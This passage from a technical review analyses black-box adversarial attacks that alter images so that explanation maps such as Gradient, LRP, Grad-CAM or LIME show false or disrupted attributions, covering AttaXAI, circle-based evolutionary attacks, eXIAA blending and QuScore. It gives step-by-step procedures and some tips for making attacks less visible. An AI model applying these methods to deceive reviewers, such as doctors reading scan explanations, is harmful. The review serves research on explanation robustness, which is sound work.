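Spreading the random directions more evenly might reduce the error. Tamam and colleagues tried Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each pixel separately. To draw n candidates, it divides the range of the Gaussian into n intervals of equal probability and takes one random value from each. It does this for every pixel and assigns the values to the candidates in a random order, independent of the order for the other pixels. For n = 4, the boundaries are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 standard deviations, so each pixel gets two negative and two positive values. With ordinary sampling, all four could be positive.

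There is a good reason not to expect much from this. In the linear case, the estimate for pixel j is the average of

gⱼeⱼ² + Σ gₖeₖeⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other pixels k. Latin hypercube sampling makes the first term more accurate because that term depends on one pixel only. But nearly all of the error comes from the 150,527 products in the second term. Each product involves two different pixels, and the method shuffles these independently, so the products remain about as random as before. It does help the formula without mirrored pairs in another way. Each pixel's values add up to nearly zero, which largely cancels the constant part of the loss.

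Tamam and colleagues compared the two kinds of sampling and reported that the choice "has no effect" on how much the attack changed the image. That comparison doesn't cover how closely the new explanation map matched its target.

Another option is to choose directions at right angles to one another. According to *Distributed Black-Box Optimization via Error Correcting Codes* (2019), earlier work had shown that this lowers the estimator's error. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly suggests replacing independent samples with dependent ones to reduce variance. For large images, the gain is negligible because random directions in 150,528 dimensions are already almost perpendicular. In the linear case, n perpendicular directions of equal length give a cosine of about √(n/d) instead of √(n/(n + d)), and with n = 50 both are about 0.018.

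Fifty slopes give only 50 components of a gradient that has 150,528, however well the samples are spread. To do much better per query, an attacker has to search fewer dimensions or start with some idea of where the gradient points.

### Relation to CMA-ES and genetic algorithms

The best-known evolution strategy, CMA-ES, also samples from a Gaussian, but it learns the full covariance matrix and can stretch the cloud along promising directions. Wierstra and colleagues show that its updates are nearly the same as those of one version of NES. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the covariance matrix would have about 11.3 billion independent entries, so the attack described here uses a round cloud with a single σ. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates rather than a distribution, selects the better ones, and mutates or recombines them. NES discards its candidates after each round and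 keeps only the centre and σ.

### Does NES find the global optimum?

Tamam and colleagues give three reasons for using evolution strategies. The first two are that the computation is easy to parallelise and needs no backpropagation. They also claim that evolution strategies are effective at finding global optima in complex, high-dimensional spaces and can often bypass local optima that would trap gradient-based methods, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the first two reasons.

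In some simple cases, an evolution strategy can get past local peaks if σ is large enough. Lehman and colleagues built a landscape in which fitness rises towards a goal but is interrupted by a series of small peaks. With σ = 0.16, the search passed over the peaks and reached the best region. With σ = 0.048, it jumped from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one, and with σ = 0.002 it never left the first. In another landscape, a search with σ = 0.18 crossed a gap where fitness was zero to reach a better region. When there was nothing better on the other side, it stopped at the edge. Gradient descent with enough momentum also crossed the gap in the first case, but it went over the edge in the second case too.

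So averaging removes obstacles that are narrow compared with σ, but a wide basin remains after the blurring and can trap the search. These landscapes also had only two dimensions, so a few candidates could cover the surroundings. In an image, a candidate typically moves by only about σ along any given direction, and 50 candidates explore very few directions.

Wierstra and colleagues are more cautious about their own method. On one benchmark, most runs ended in a local optimum, and they recommend restarting the search several times. With one of their restart schedules, the search reliably found the global optimum within 300,000 evaluations, but every success was about ten times slower. Their success rates on functions with many optima come from five-dimensional problems.

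They also explain how averaging can stop the search from moving to a better basin. If one candidate lands in a better basin, the update still averages over the whole population, so the centre usually stays in the old one. To make use of rare long jumps, they switched to a version that moves straight to any candidate that beats the best one so far, and combined it with the Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values than a Gaussian. On a benchmark with randomly placed optima, this beat the same version with Gaussian samples by a factor of two to three.

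Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, the group behind AttaXAI, don't treat the problem as solved either. In their later survey, *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023), they write that researchers in evolutionary computation have long known about deceptive optima, where following the objective too closely early on leads to a poor solution.

A fairly good local optimum close to the starting image is more useful to an attacker than the global optimum. The loss doesn't measure how much the image has changed, so its lowest point could be an image that looks nothing like the original. In many of Tamam and colleagues' runs, the map error levelled off after about 25,000 of the 50,000 queries. A local optimum could explain that, but so could noisy gradient estimates or a target map that no image close to the original can match.

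## AttaXAI step by step, and what its experiments showed

AttaXAI applies this search to an image and stops after 50,000 queries. Tamam and colleagues posted their paper in November 2022, revised it twice, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2023. The published version omits some details of the method that would help readers interpret the results.

### One generation

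The attacker starts with the original image x, its outputs f(x) and the target map g(x_target). In evolutionary computation, one round of the search is called a generation, the candidates in it are the population, and the number computed for each candidate is its fitness. AttaXAI's fitness is a loss, so lower is better:

L = α ‖g(x_adv) − g(x_target)‖² + β ‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖²

This is the loss from the gradient attack, with a separate weight for each term. The squares appear in the pseudocode but not in the equation in the paper's main text.

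In each generation, AttaXAI runs one round of NES. It makes one query for each of λ noisy candidates, then updates the image and σ. The explanation maps are always for the original label, and the learning rate falls by 0.1% after every generation.

This example has only four candidates and follows one pixel, whose current value is 0.50. The numbers are invented, but the errors are about as large as those Tamam and colleagues report for ImageNet. With σ = 0.1, a random draw of e = 1.2 gives this pixel a value of 0.62 in candidate A.

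| Candidate | e at this pixel | α × map error | β × output error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 115 | 14 | 129 |
| B | −0.4 | 121 | 9 | 130 |
| C | 0.3 | 118 | 9 | 127 |
| D | −1.1 | 122 | 12 | 134 |

Candidate A matches the target map best, but C has the lowest loss because it disturbs the outputs less. The estimated gradient for this pixel is

(129 × 1.2 − 130 × 0.4 + 127 × 0.3 − 134 × 1.1) / (4 × 0.1) = −16.25

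The gradient is negative, so the loss should fall as the pixel gets brighter. With a learning rate of 0.0001, subtracting the gradient raises the pixel from 0.50 to about 0.5016. The same four losses also give the updates for σ and for every other pixel, using that pixel's own values of e.

### A plus sign where a minus should be

The pseudocode adds the gradient to the image instead of subtracting it, and does the same for σ. In the example, this would darken the pixel to about 0.4984 and raise the loss. As printed, the algorithm would move the explanation away from the target map, so the program that produced the results must reverse the sign somewhere.

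In a March 2023 version of the paper, Tamam and colleagues describe the update as gradient ascent and write that they replaced the fitness values with their ranks, as Salimans and colleagues had done. If the candidate with the lowest loss gets the highest rank, the plus sign is correct. In the example, C, A, B and D would get weights of 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. The weighted sum of their e values is 0.97, so adding a multiple of it makes the pixel brighter. The published version doesn't mention ranks, but the growth of the image error in the experiments suggests that the program used them.

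### Why the weights are so large

Tamam and colleagues set α to 10¹¹ for ImageNet and 10⁷ for CIFAR100, a dataset of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. They set β to 10⁶ for both. They write that they chose values that worked in practice, following Dombrowski and colleagues.

α has to be large because the squared map errors are tiny, as they were in the gradient attack. If every map sums to one, an ImageNet map divides that total among 50,176 pixels and a CIFAR100 map among only 1,024. The average score is therefore 49 times smaller on ImageNet, and a squared error of the same relative size is about 2,400 times smaller, which is why ImageNet needs the larger α.

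Only the ratio between the weights α and β affects the search, because multiplying both by ten and dividing the learning rates by ten would leave every step unchanged. α is 100,000 times β on ImageNet and ten times β on CIFAR100.

The ImageNet weights are the same as those Dombrowski and colleagues used for VGG-16. But for CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size as those in CIFAR100, Dombrowski and colleagues used 10⁷ and 10². Tamam and colleagues gave the output error 10,000 times as much weight on CIFAR100 as Dombrowski and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

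### Keeping the image close to the original

AttaXAI's loss, like the gradient attack's, has no term for the change to the image. In the March 2023 version, Tamam and colleagues report that adding the squared distance between the two images didn't improve the results. They instead relied on a small amount of noise, which they reduced by 0.1% every generation. The published version mentions the shrinking learning rate, but not the extra term or the shrinking noise.

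The extra term in the fitness function didn't help, possibly because it goes through the same noisy estimate as the other terms. But the attacker has both images and can compute the gradient of the distance between them exactly, without querying the model. The attacker could use this gradient to move the altered image slightly towards the original after every generation. Neither version of the paper describes an attempt to do this.

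The pseudocode also omits the gradient attack's clamping step, so pixel values can fall outside the range an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who had to upload a file would need to clamp the values and check that the image still produced the false explanation.

### The experiments

Tamam and colleagues attacked four pretrained networks: VGG16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR100. They tested five explanation methods on each network: Gradient, Gradient × Input, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. For each of the 20 combinations, they used 100 random pairs of images. One image in each pair supplied the target map, and the attack altered the other. In total, they ran 2,000 attacks using 100 million queries. The appendix also compares eight settings of the population size, learning rate and sampling method.

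The researchers ran the networks on their own machines and computed the explanation maps with Captum, an open-source library. The search used only what a black-box attacker would see, but they did not test it on an online service, which might limit queries or round its scores.

The predicted label stayed the same in every attack. The table gives the mean errors after 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

| Network and dataset | Map error | Output error | Image error |
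|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ → 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ → 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 → 0.033 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ → 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.010 → 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ (sic) |
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ → 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ → 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.010 → 0.034 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.010 → 0.034 |

The final image error for Inception-v3 is printed as 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is almost certainly a misprint for 3.3 × 10⁻², or 0.033. The errors at 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 queries are 0.017, 0.022 and 0.027, the same as for VGG16 on ImageNet. A fall from 0.027 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ would mean the attack had restored the original image almost perfectly while still improving the false explanation.

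The extra 40,000 queries reduced the map error by a quarter to a third, but more than tripled the image error. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the last 20,000 queries alone reduced the map error by 12% and raised the image error by half. Since many runs had levelled off by about 25,000 queries, an attacker who wants to avoid notice would often do better to stop there.

The errors also reflect the unusual weights used on CIFAR100. If the weights apply to mean squared errors, as they do for Dombrowski and colleagues' maps, the map error contributed about 11 to VGG16's loss on CIFAR100 after 10,000 queries, and the output error about 360. On ImageNet, they contributed about 120 and 10. The CIFAR100 search could therefore reduce its loss much more by restoring the output than by matching the map. By the end, the output error had fallen to about a ninth of its starting value, and the map error to three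 quarters. A smaller β might have produced a closer match to the target map.

It is unclear how much the outputs changed, because the paper's text describes the error in terms of probabilities but its pseudocode uses logits. If the error for VGG16 on ImageNet is a mean over 1,000 probabilities, the distance between the old and new output vectors is about 0.075, which could mean that about 0.05 of probability moved from one class to another. Dombrowski and colleagues reported a median distance of around 0.001 for their gradient attack. If the error was instead computed on logits, a distance of 0.075 would barely change the probabilities.

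### How close are the maps?

A map error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ means little without the scale of the maps, and the paper doesn't say whether they sum to one. Dombrowski and colleagues' maps do, and the reported errors suggest that AttaXAI's do too. VGG16's final map error is about 1,000 times larger on CIFAR100 than on ImageNet, roughly in line with the factor of 2,400 that normalising the maps to sum to one would produce.

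If the ImageNet maps sum to one, the average pixel score is 1/50,176, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. The square root of the final mean squared error for VGG16 is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the typical error at a pixel is 1.4 times the average score. On CIFAR100, the same calculation gives a typical error about equal to the average score for both networks.

These errors are not small on the maps' own scale, but the match could still be good. A few very bright pixels can have scores far above the average, and a map that gets them mostly right may look convincing. For two maps with the same mean and the same variance v, the mean squared error is

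2v(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between them, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for unrelated ones. The next table applies this formula to maps that sum to one over 50,176 pixels, with three different distributions of scores.

| Scores in both maps | Error if the maps are unrelated | Correlation at an error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Correlation at an error of 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from zero to twice the average | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | impossible | 0.62 |
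| Exponential: many low scores, few high ones | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0.87 |
| Equal on a tenth of the pixels, zero elsewhere | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The reported mean error is what two unrelated maps would give if the scores were exponentially distributed, but it means a close match if a tenth of the pixels hold all the scores.

The last column is there because Tamam and colleagues write that, for most settings, the attack on VGG16 and ImageNet reached an error of about 10⁻¹⁰. The only exception they give is Guided Backpropagation, which they call ten times more robust. Four methods at 10⁻¹⁰ and one at 10⁻⁹ would average 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their table. A few failed runs could have raised the mean, or the table may include settings where the attack did worse. If 10⁻¹⁰ is typical of the four easier methods, the attack achieved a fairly good match on them even with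 exponential scores.

The correlation itself would settle the question. Dombrowski and colleagues reported it along with the squared error, but Tamam and colleagues use only the squared error. Their table also starts at 10,000 queries, so it doesn't show how different the two maps were before the attack.

### How visible is the change?

The image error has a similar problem, because the paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.033 means that a pixel value typically changes by 0.18, or 46 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which anyone would notice. But programs usually standardise ImageNet pictures first, dividing each value by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the error was measured on that scale, the typical change is about 10 steps, which a viewer might miss in grass or fur but could see as grain in a clear sky.

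Tamam and colleagues toned down their description of the perturbation. The March 2023 abstract calls it imperceptible to the human eye. The published abstract drops that phrase, and the text calls the perturbation "usually unnoticeable", although the conclusion still describes it as undetectable. An online listing of the journal article still shows the older abstract.

Most of the change to the image is probably noise that doesn't help the attack. The image errors are almost the same for all four networks, even though their image sizes and losses differ. Ranking the candidates would explain this, because every population of a given size then uses the same set of weights, which makes the steps about equally long for any network. If the attack used raw losses instead, larger differences between candidates would produce larger steps.

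The growth of the image error also points to noise. If every step went in the same direction, the squared distance from the original would grow with the square of the total movement. If the directions were random, it would grow much more slowly, because the steps would partly cancel. With a fixed σ and the learning rate falling by 0.1% per generation, one can compare the errors at 10,000 and 50,000 queries:

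| Population size | Growth if all steps go the same way | Growth if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 times | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 17 times | 3.5 times |

The reported growth of 3.3 or 3.4 times is consistent with random directions, as expected in so many dimensions. Tamam and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate and a smaller population each changed the image more, which fits this pattern. An attacker who could remove some of the accumulated noise might get the same false explanation with a much less visible change.

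### Which methods were hardest to attack?

Tamam and colleagues rank the explanation methods by their final map errors. Gradient had the smallest error in every experiment, so they call it the least robust. Guided Backpropagation had the largest error on VGG16 and MobileNet, although DeepLIFT was about as hard to attack on VGG16 with CIFAR100. But on Inception-v3, Guided Backpropagation was among the easiest to attack, with an error close to Gradient's, while LRP, DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input were harder. Their general conclusion that Guided Backpropagation is the most robust method thus doesn't hold for one of the four networks.

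Its maps depend relatively little on the network's weights, so they probably depend more on the visible content of the image, which the attacker can't change much. That may be why it resisted the attack on the others, but it doesn't explain the result on Inception-v3. Tamam and colleagues don't explain that result either.

The ranking also has a more basic problem, which is that squared errors aren't comparable between methods whose maps have different distributions. In the table of correlations, unrelated maps with all their scores on a tenth of the pixels differ nine times as much as unrelated maps with exponentially distributed scores. If Guided Backpropagation produces more concentrated maps on VGG16, its error could be ten times larger even if the attack works equally well. Dividing each error by the error before the attack would give a fairer ranking.

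The comparison between networks has the same weakness. On CIFAR100, MobileNet's final map error was slightly higher than VGG16's, and Tamam and colleagues suspect that VGG16 is easier to attack because it has more parameters. But Inception-v3 has far fewer parameters than VGG16, and its map error on ImageNet was lower. The ImageNet comparison is also unreliable, because Inception-v3 normally takes larger images. When maps sum to one, a larger map has lower scores and therefore smaller errors.

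### What the pictures add

The best evidence that the attack works is the 20 visual examples that Tamam and colleagues show, one for each explanation method on each network. They describe the altered images as virtually identical to the originals and the new maps as essentially identical to their targets. If an example's new map matches its target, the attack worked on that image, whatever the scale of the errors.

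But 20 examples from 2,000 attacks don't show how often the attack works, and Tamam and colleagues report no success rate. They also don't explain how they selected the examples, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues published the results of all their runs. Tamam and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the maps.

The AttaXAI paper notes that a smaller distance between the maps doesn't necessarily make an attack more "convincing", and it calls for a better measure. This weakens the case for judging the attack by squared error, whether the error looks small or, on the maps' own scale, rather large. The paper also leaves open how to predict whether an attack will succeed and how many queries it will take.

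### What the claim to be first covers

In their abstract, Tamam and colleagues describe AttaXAI as, to their knowledge, the first method of its kind in a black-box setting. In the body of the paper, they claim more specifically that it is the first black-box attack on gradient-based explanation methods in image classification. The restriction to images matters because they cite an earlier black-box attack, by Kuppa and Le-Khac in 2020, that used tabular data.

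Tamam and colleagues call an attack without any feedback from the model "fully black-box" and leave it for future work. They treat it as more restricted than an attack that uses scores and explanation maps.

The AttaXAI paper also describes the attack as independent of the explanation method. The algorithm doesn't depend on how the system computes its map, so an attacker could run it unchanged against LIME or SHAP. But all five methods in the experiments use the network's internals, and there is no evidence on how well the attack would work against methods that only query the model.

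The evidence that AttaXAI can produce arbitrary target maps is similarly limited, because every target in Tamam and colleagues' experiments was the map of another image from the same dataset. Dombrowski and colleagues, by contrast, made an explanation map display the words "this explanation was manipulated", a map that no natural photograph would produce.

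## Other black-box attacks: fewer parameters, a single step, or a surrogate model

AttaXAI uses 50,000 queries per image because it adjusts 150,528 pixel values with very little information about which direction to change each one. An attacker can use fewer queries by searching over fewer parameters, by copying pixels from another image without any search, or by running most of the attack on their own surrogate model.

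### Circles instead of pixels

In *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025) cover the image with semi-transparent coloured circles and adjust them with an evolution strategy. They argue in the abstract that black-box attacks on explanations typically change individual pixels, need many queries, and work poorly against coarser methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. Tamam and colleagues didn't test AttaXAI on either.

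Phoenix Williams, the first author, had already used circles to make classifiers output wrong labels. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) describes each circle with seven numbers between 0 and 1: two for the centre's position, one for the radius, three for the colour and one for the transparency. Williams and Li took the idea from evolutionary art, in which a program approximates a picture with overlapping shapes. A hundred circles take 700 numbers, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, about 215 times as many.

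For example, suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.60 and lies under a circle with a red value of 0.90 and an opacity of 30%. With the usual blending rule, the new value is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.69. Williams and Li allow no value to change by more than 0.05, so they reduce it to 0.65. A change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Their search keeps only one set of circles. Each round, it copies the set and changes some of one circle's numbers, either by shifting them or by replacing them with new random values. Sometimes it also changes the order of the circles, which matters because later circles lie on top of earlier ones. It then makes one query and keeps the copy if the score has improved. The longer the search goes without an improvement, the more often it replaces numbers instead of shifting them.

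Williams and Li tested this on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries per attack. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. With 100 circles, the attack succeeded in 98%, 94% and 99% of cases on the three networks. Successful attacks took about 890 to 1,090 queries on average, or roughly nine to eleven per circle.

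The low number of parameters only partly explains this result, because the kind of change also matters. With five circles, or 35 numbers, the success rate was below 60% on all three networks, and successful runs took more queries. Williams and Li also compared their attack with an NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which they restricted to an 8 × 8 colour grid enlarged to the size of the image. That search adjusts only 192 numbers, yet it succeeded less often than the circles did. Williams and Li suspect that noise concentrated in small patches exploits a weakness of the networks.

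Williams and Li's *CamoPatch* (2023) used the same seven numbers per circle on ImageNet photographs, which are larger than 32 × 32 images and might have defeated an attack that worked on those. It built a square patch out of circles and placed it on the photograph to change the label. When two candidates both fooled the classifier, it kept the one closer to the original. AttaXAI has no such rule, but one might help in attacks on explanations. Once the map matched the target closely enough, an attacker could prefer candidates that changed the image less.

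These two earlier attacks need only class probabilities. To change an explanation, the attacker must score each set of circles by the explanation map it produces, so the system must return that map with every query, as AttaXAI also requires.

Williams and colleagues claim in their abstract that the new attack outperforms the state of the art on medical and natural images, but the abstract includes no success rates or query counts. It also does not specify whether the attack can reproduce a chosen target map or only disrupts the original one.

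### Why broad shapes suit coarse explanations

Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer, which in VGG-16 outputs grids of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels. If an attacker changes the 256 pixels in a block by random amounts of about 0.05 each, the changes mostly cancel, and the block's average moves by only about 0.003. A circle that raises all 256 pixels by 0.05 moves the average by 0.05.

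The right fine-grained pattern can have a large effect on a network's deeper layers, because the network does more than average its pixels. But that pattern is hard to find without gradients, since most of each NES step in 150,528 dimensions is random noise that cancels out. With 50 mirrored pairs, adjusting only 700 numbers would raise the step's cosine with the true gradient from 0.018 to about 0.26.

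LIME is coarse for a different reason. It usually divides an image into patches of similar colour, masks whole patches at random, and gives each patch a single score based on how the model's output changes. Changing scattered pixels within a patch may have little effect on its score. A coloured circle can change several patches at once, as well as where LIME draws their borders. Because the masking is random, two queries with the same image can return slightly different maps. An attacker needs to change the map by more than this variation, and broad shapes are more likely to do so.

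Attacks that use circles are at a disadvantage against detailed maps. A Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 has only 196 values before the method stretches it, while a Gradient map has at least one for each of 50,176 pixels. With 700 numbers, an attacker may be able to control all 196 values but not 50,176 separately. Disrupting a detailed map should be much easier than reproducing a target in detail. Williams and colleagues nevertheless describe their attack as adaptable to methods with different levels of detail.

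*Black-box Adversarial Attack against Visual Interpreters for Deep Neural Networks* uses a different evolution strategy to attack coarse image explanations, such as Grad-CAM maps. The attack moves the focus of the explanation to another place without changing the label. It uses Sep-CMA-ES, a version of CMA-ES that learns how much to vary each coordinate but ignores correlations between coordinates. This makes it practical for large images, where the full covariance matrix would be far too big. Hirose, Mukaida and Ono (2024), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Image Interpreters under Black-box Condition*, also used an evolutionary algorithm to attack image explanations, but with a chosen target.

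### Blending in pixels from another image

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, don't search at all. They take the pixels that matter most in one image and blend them faintly into another:

1. Submit the original image x and find the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability.
2. Among the available images of that class, choose the one that the classifier recognises with the most confidence. Call it x′.
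3. Obtain the explanation map of x′, and select the fraction k of its positive entries with the highest scores. An entry here is one colour channel of one pixel.
4. At the selected entries, replace x with a weighted average of the two images, and leave the rest of x unchanged.

The blending formula for a selected entry is

x_adv = (1 − α) x + α x′

where α is now the weight of the second image, not the weight on the map error as in AttaXAI. For example, if a red value is 200 in the dog photograph and 80 at the same place in the cat photograph, α = 0.06 gives 0.94 × 200 + 0.06 × 80 = 192.8. No value can change by more than α times the full range, which is about 8 steps out of 255 for α = 0.03 and 38 steps for α = 0.15.

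Pesce and colleagues choose the runner-up class because the classifier most readily confuses it with the right one. On CIFAR-10, images from this class changed the explanation at least as much as images from any other class. They didn't repeat this comparison on ImageNet because, with 1,000 classes, it would have taken too much computation.

The attacker needs the scores for x and the explanation map for x′. The system doesn't have to return a map for the altered image, although without one the attacker can't check whether the attack worked. Choosing the x′ with the most confident prediction takes one query per candidate, or 50 queries if the attacker uses all of ImageNet's validation images for a class. The whole attack can therefore take fewer than 100 queries.

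The attack is untargeted: it doesn't use a target map, so the attacker gives up control over the new explanation. Pesce and colleagues measure how far the new map is from the old one, but not whether it resembles the map of x′ or any other particular map. An attacker could use the method to obscure the real explanation, but not to direct a doctor's attention to a chosen part of a scan.

### Does blending do more than noise?

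Even random noise changes many explanation maps, so Pesce and colleagues compared their attack with Gaussian noise. They tested both on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. They used saliency maps (Gradient maps without the signs), Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT SHAP (which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs) as explanation methods.

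They measure the change in a map by summing the absolute differences entry by entry and dividing by the total absolute score of the original map. Two unrelated maps of the same size would differ by 100% if their scores were positive and exponentially distributed, or by 141% if they were normally distributed around zero. The measure also counts changes of scale, so doubling every score gives 100% even though the heatmap looks the same after normalisation.

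The table shows results for blending with α = 0.06 and k = 0.1, for noise at the same setting, and for noise at one of the stronger settings Pesce and colleagues tested. The figure in brackets is the average change, in percentage points, in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction.

| Network and method | Blending | Noise, same setting | Noise, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency | 61% (2.5) | 52% (0.9) | 62% (1.9) |
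| ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients | 58% (2.3) | 54% (0.9) | 62% (1.4) |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% (2.3) | 50% (0.9) | 57% (1.4) |
| ViT-B16, saliency | 75% (1.8) | 41% (0.5) | 75% (1.7) |
| ViT-B16, Integrated Gradients | 62% (2.6) | 25% (0.5) | 65% (1.7) |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109% (2.4) | 56% (0.5) | 113% (2.2) |

At the same setting, blending changes the maps more than noise does, by a small amount for ResNet-18 and by roughly a factor of two for ViT-B16. Pesce and colleagues conclude that the transformer's explanations are more vulnerable to their attack, even though its predictions are more stable. But when they blended only the top 1% of positive entries on ResNet-18, noise changed the maps more for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, at every value of α.

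Blending looks less impressive when compared with the last column. The stronger noise changes the maps about as much as blending does, or more, and it changes the confidence less. On these numbers, an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the explanation and preserve the prediction could use more noise instead.

The remaining possible advantage of blending is that its changes may be harder to see than the stronger noise. Pesce and colleagues plot the structural similarity between the altered and original images but don't tabulate it. They report that similarity is high, and that at equal settings the blended images resemble the originals slightly less than the noisy ones do. A fair test would adjust the two methods until the images were equally similar to the originals and then compare the maps. Pesce and colleagues also didn't ask people to look for the changes, and they deliberately included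 settings where the changes are quite visible.

The abstract also overstates how little the predictions change. It claims that the explanations change dramatically while the predicted probabilities don't change, but blending changed the confidence by more than ten percentage points at some of the strongest settings, and by less than five on average at most others. This measure covers only the originally predicted class, so it is weaker than requiring all K outputs to stay nearly the same.

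### Changing the label and keeping the explanation

An attacker who wants a wrong label with an explanation that still looks right can use a loss of the form

L = −log p_t(x_adv) + λ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

where p_t is the probability of the wrong label that the attacker wants and λ sets the weight of the map error. The image's own map is now the target, so the map error starts at zero, and the attacker has to keep it small while the label changes.

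If the attack changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", the system will normally compute a map for "cat", and that map has to resemble the original one for "dog". With a coarse method, the two maps may easily be similar because both are likely to highlight the animal.

An attacker without access to the target's weights can start with a surrogate, a model they own and use in place of the target. They have the surrogate's gradients, so they can run an ordinary white-box attack on it. The resulting image often fools other networks trained for the same task, and the attacker can then query the real target to correct whatever didn't transfer.

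*Target specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2022) applied this approach to AdvEdge, an earlier white-box attack on systems that combine a classifier with an explanation method. A year later, *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) introduced a version called QuScore. Both use the microbial genetic algorithm, which Inman Harvey named after the way bacteria pass genes to one another. It works like this:

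1. Prepare a small population of altered images, using the surrogate.
2. Pick two of them at random and compare their scores on the target.
3. Leave the better one as it is. Copy some of its pixel changes into the worse one, then alter the worse one slightly at random.
4. Submit the new image to get its score, and repeat from step 2.

The better image of each pair stays unchanged and keeps its known score, so the attacker only needs to query the model on the other one. This also preserves the best image found so far.

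The QuScore paper reports success rates between 95% and 100%. Its images had an average success rate of 69% on networks other than the one they were made for. The difference suggests that feedback from the actual target helps considerably, although an attacker willing to accept some failures might manage without it. The abstracts of both papers describe their attacks as query-efficient but give no query counts, so one can't compare the number of queries they need with AttaXAI's.

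Papers on these attacks usually report success as the share of altered images that get a wrong label, and measure the similarity of the explanations separately. A success rate of 95% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the altered images would convince a reviewer.

QuScore requires no knowledge of the classifier or the explanation method, and it refines its images using scores that the system returns. If those scores are only class probabilities, the attacker can't see what happens to the target's explanation and has to hope that an image which preserves the surrogate's map also preserves the target's. Different networks usually produce different maps for the same image, so an attack's effect on the map is less certain to transfer than its effect on the label. The attacker could check the target's map if the system also returned it.

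Williams and Li object to surrogates because training one may require the target's training data and a lot of computation. Their objection is weaker for ImageNet classifiers, since anyone can download a trained one, than for a hospital's model trained on private scans.

### When the system returns only a label

When a model returns only a label, without scores, an attacker can't tell whether a small change has brought the image closer to the wrong class. An evolution strategy therefore can't rank candidates until one of them gets a different label. For this reason, attacks in this setting, called decision-based attacks, often start from an image that already has the wrong label. They move it towards the original in small steps and keep only the steps that preserve the wrong label.

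*Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* presents the Dual Black-box Adversarial Attack (DBAA) as the first attempt to attack interpretable deep learning systems in a black-box setting. The attack produces images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class, while their explanations stay very similar to those of the original images.

DBAA needs less access to the target than QuScore because it doesn't require class scores. But a label alone contains no information about the explanation map, so if the system doesn't return the map, the attacker has to estimate it, for example with a surrogate model. Without the map, the attacker has more trouble guaranteeing that the explanation stays similar than that the label changes, because a single query can confirm the label.

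### Explanations in tables and in words

Kuppa and Le-Khac's 2020 attack, which Tamam and colleagues cite, used tabular data from computer security. A record in such a table might have a few dozen features, such as the length of a connection or the number of bytes sent, so searching without gradients is much easier than it is for an image with 150,528 pixel values.

Altered records are harder to keep valid than altered images. A photograph is still valid after every pixel changes by 0.01, but a record can't contain a negative number of bytes or a protocol that is 70% one type and 30% another. Malicious software also has to keep working after the attacker changes its features. The altered input therefore has to follow rules about which records are possible, rather than just look like the original, and the distance between two records may be a poor measure of whether they follow those rules.

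Black-box attacks can also target explanations written in natural language. In *Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations*, Baia and colleagues (2023) attacked a model that names the activity in a picture and writes a sentence to justify its answer. They altered the pictures so that the prediction and the sentence no longer matched. An attacker can do this by changing only the sentence or only the prediction.

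Their changes vary across the picture and are unrestricted, meaning that there is no fixed limit on how much a pixel's value can change. The altered image therefore doesn't have to be nearly identical to the original. A viewer may accept a photograph with different colours as natural even though many of its pixel values have changed a lot.

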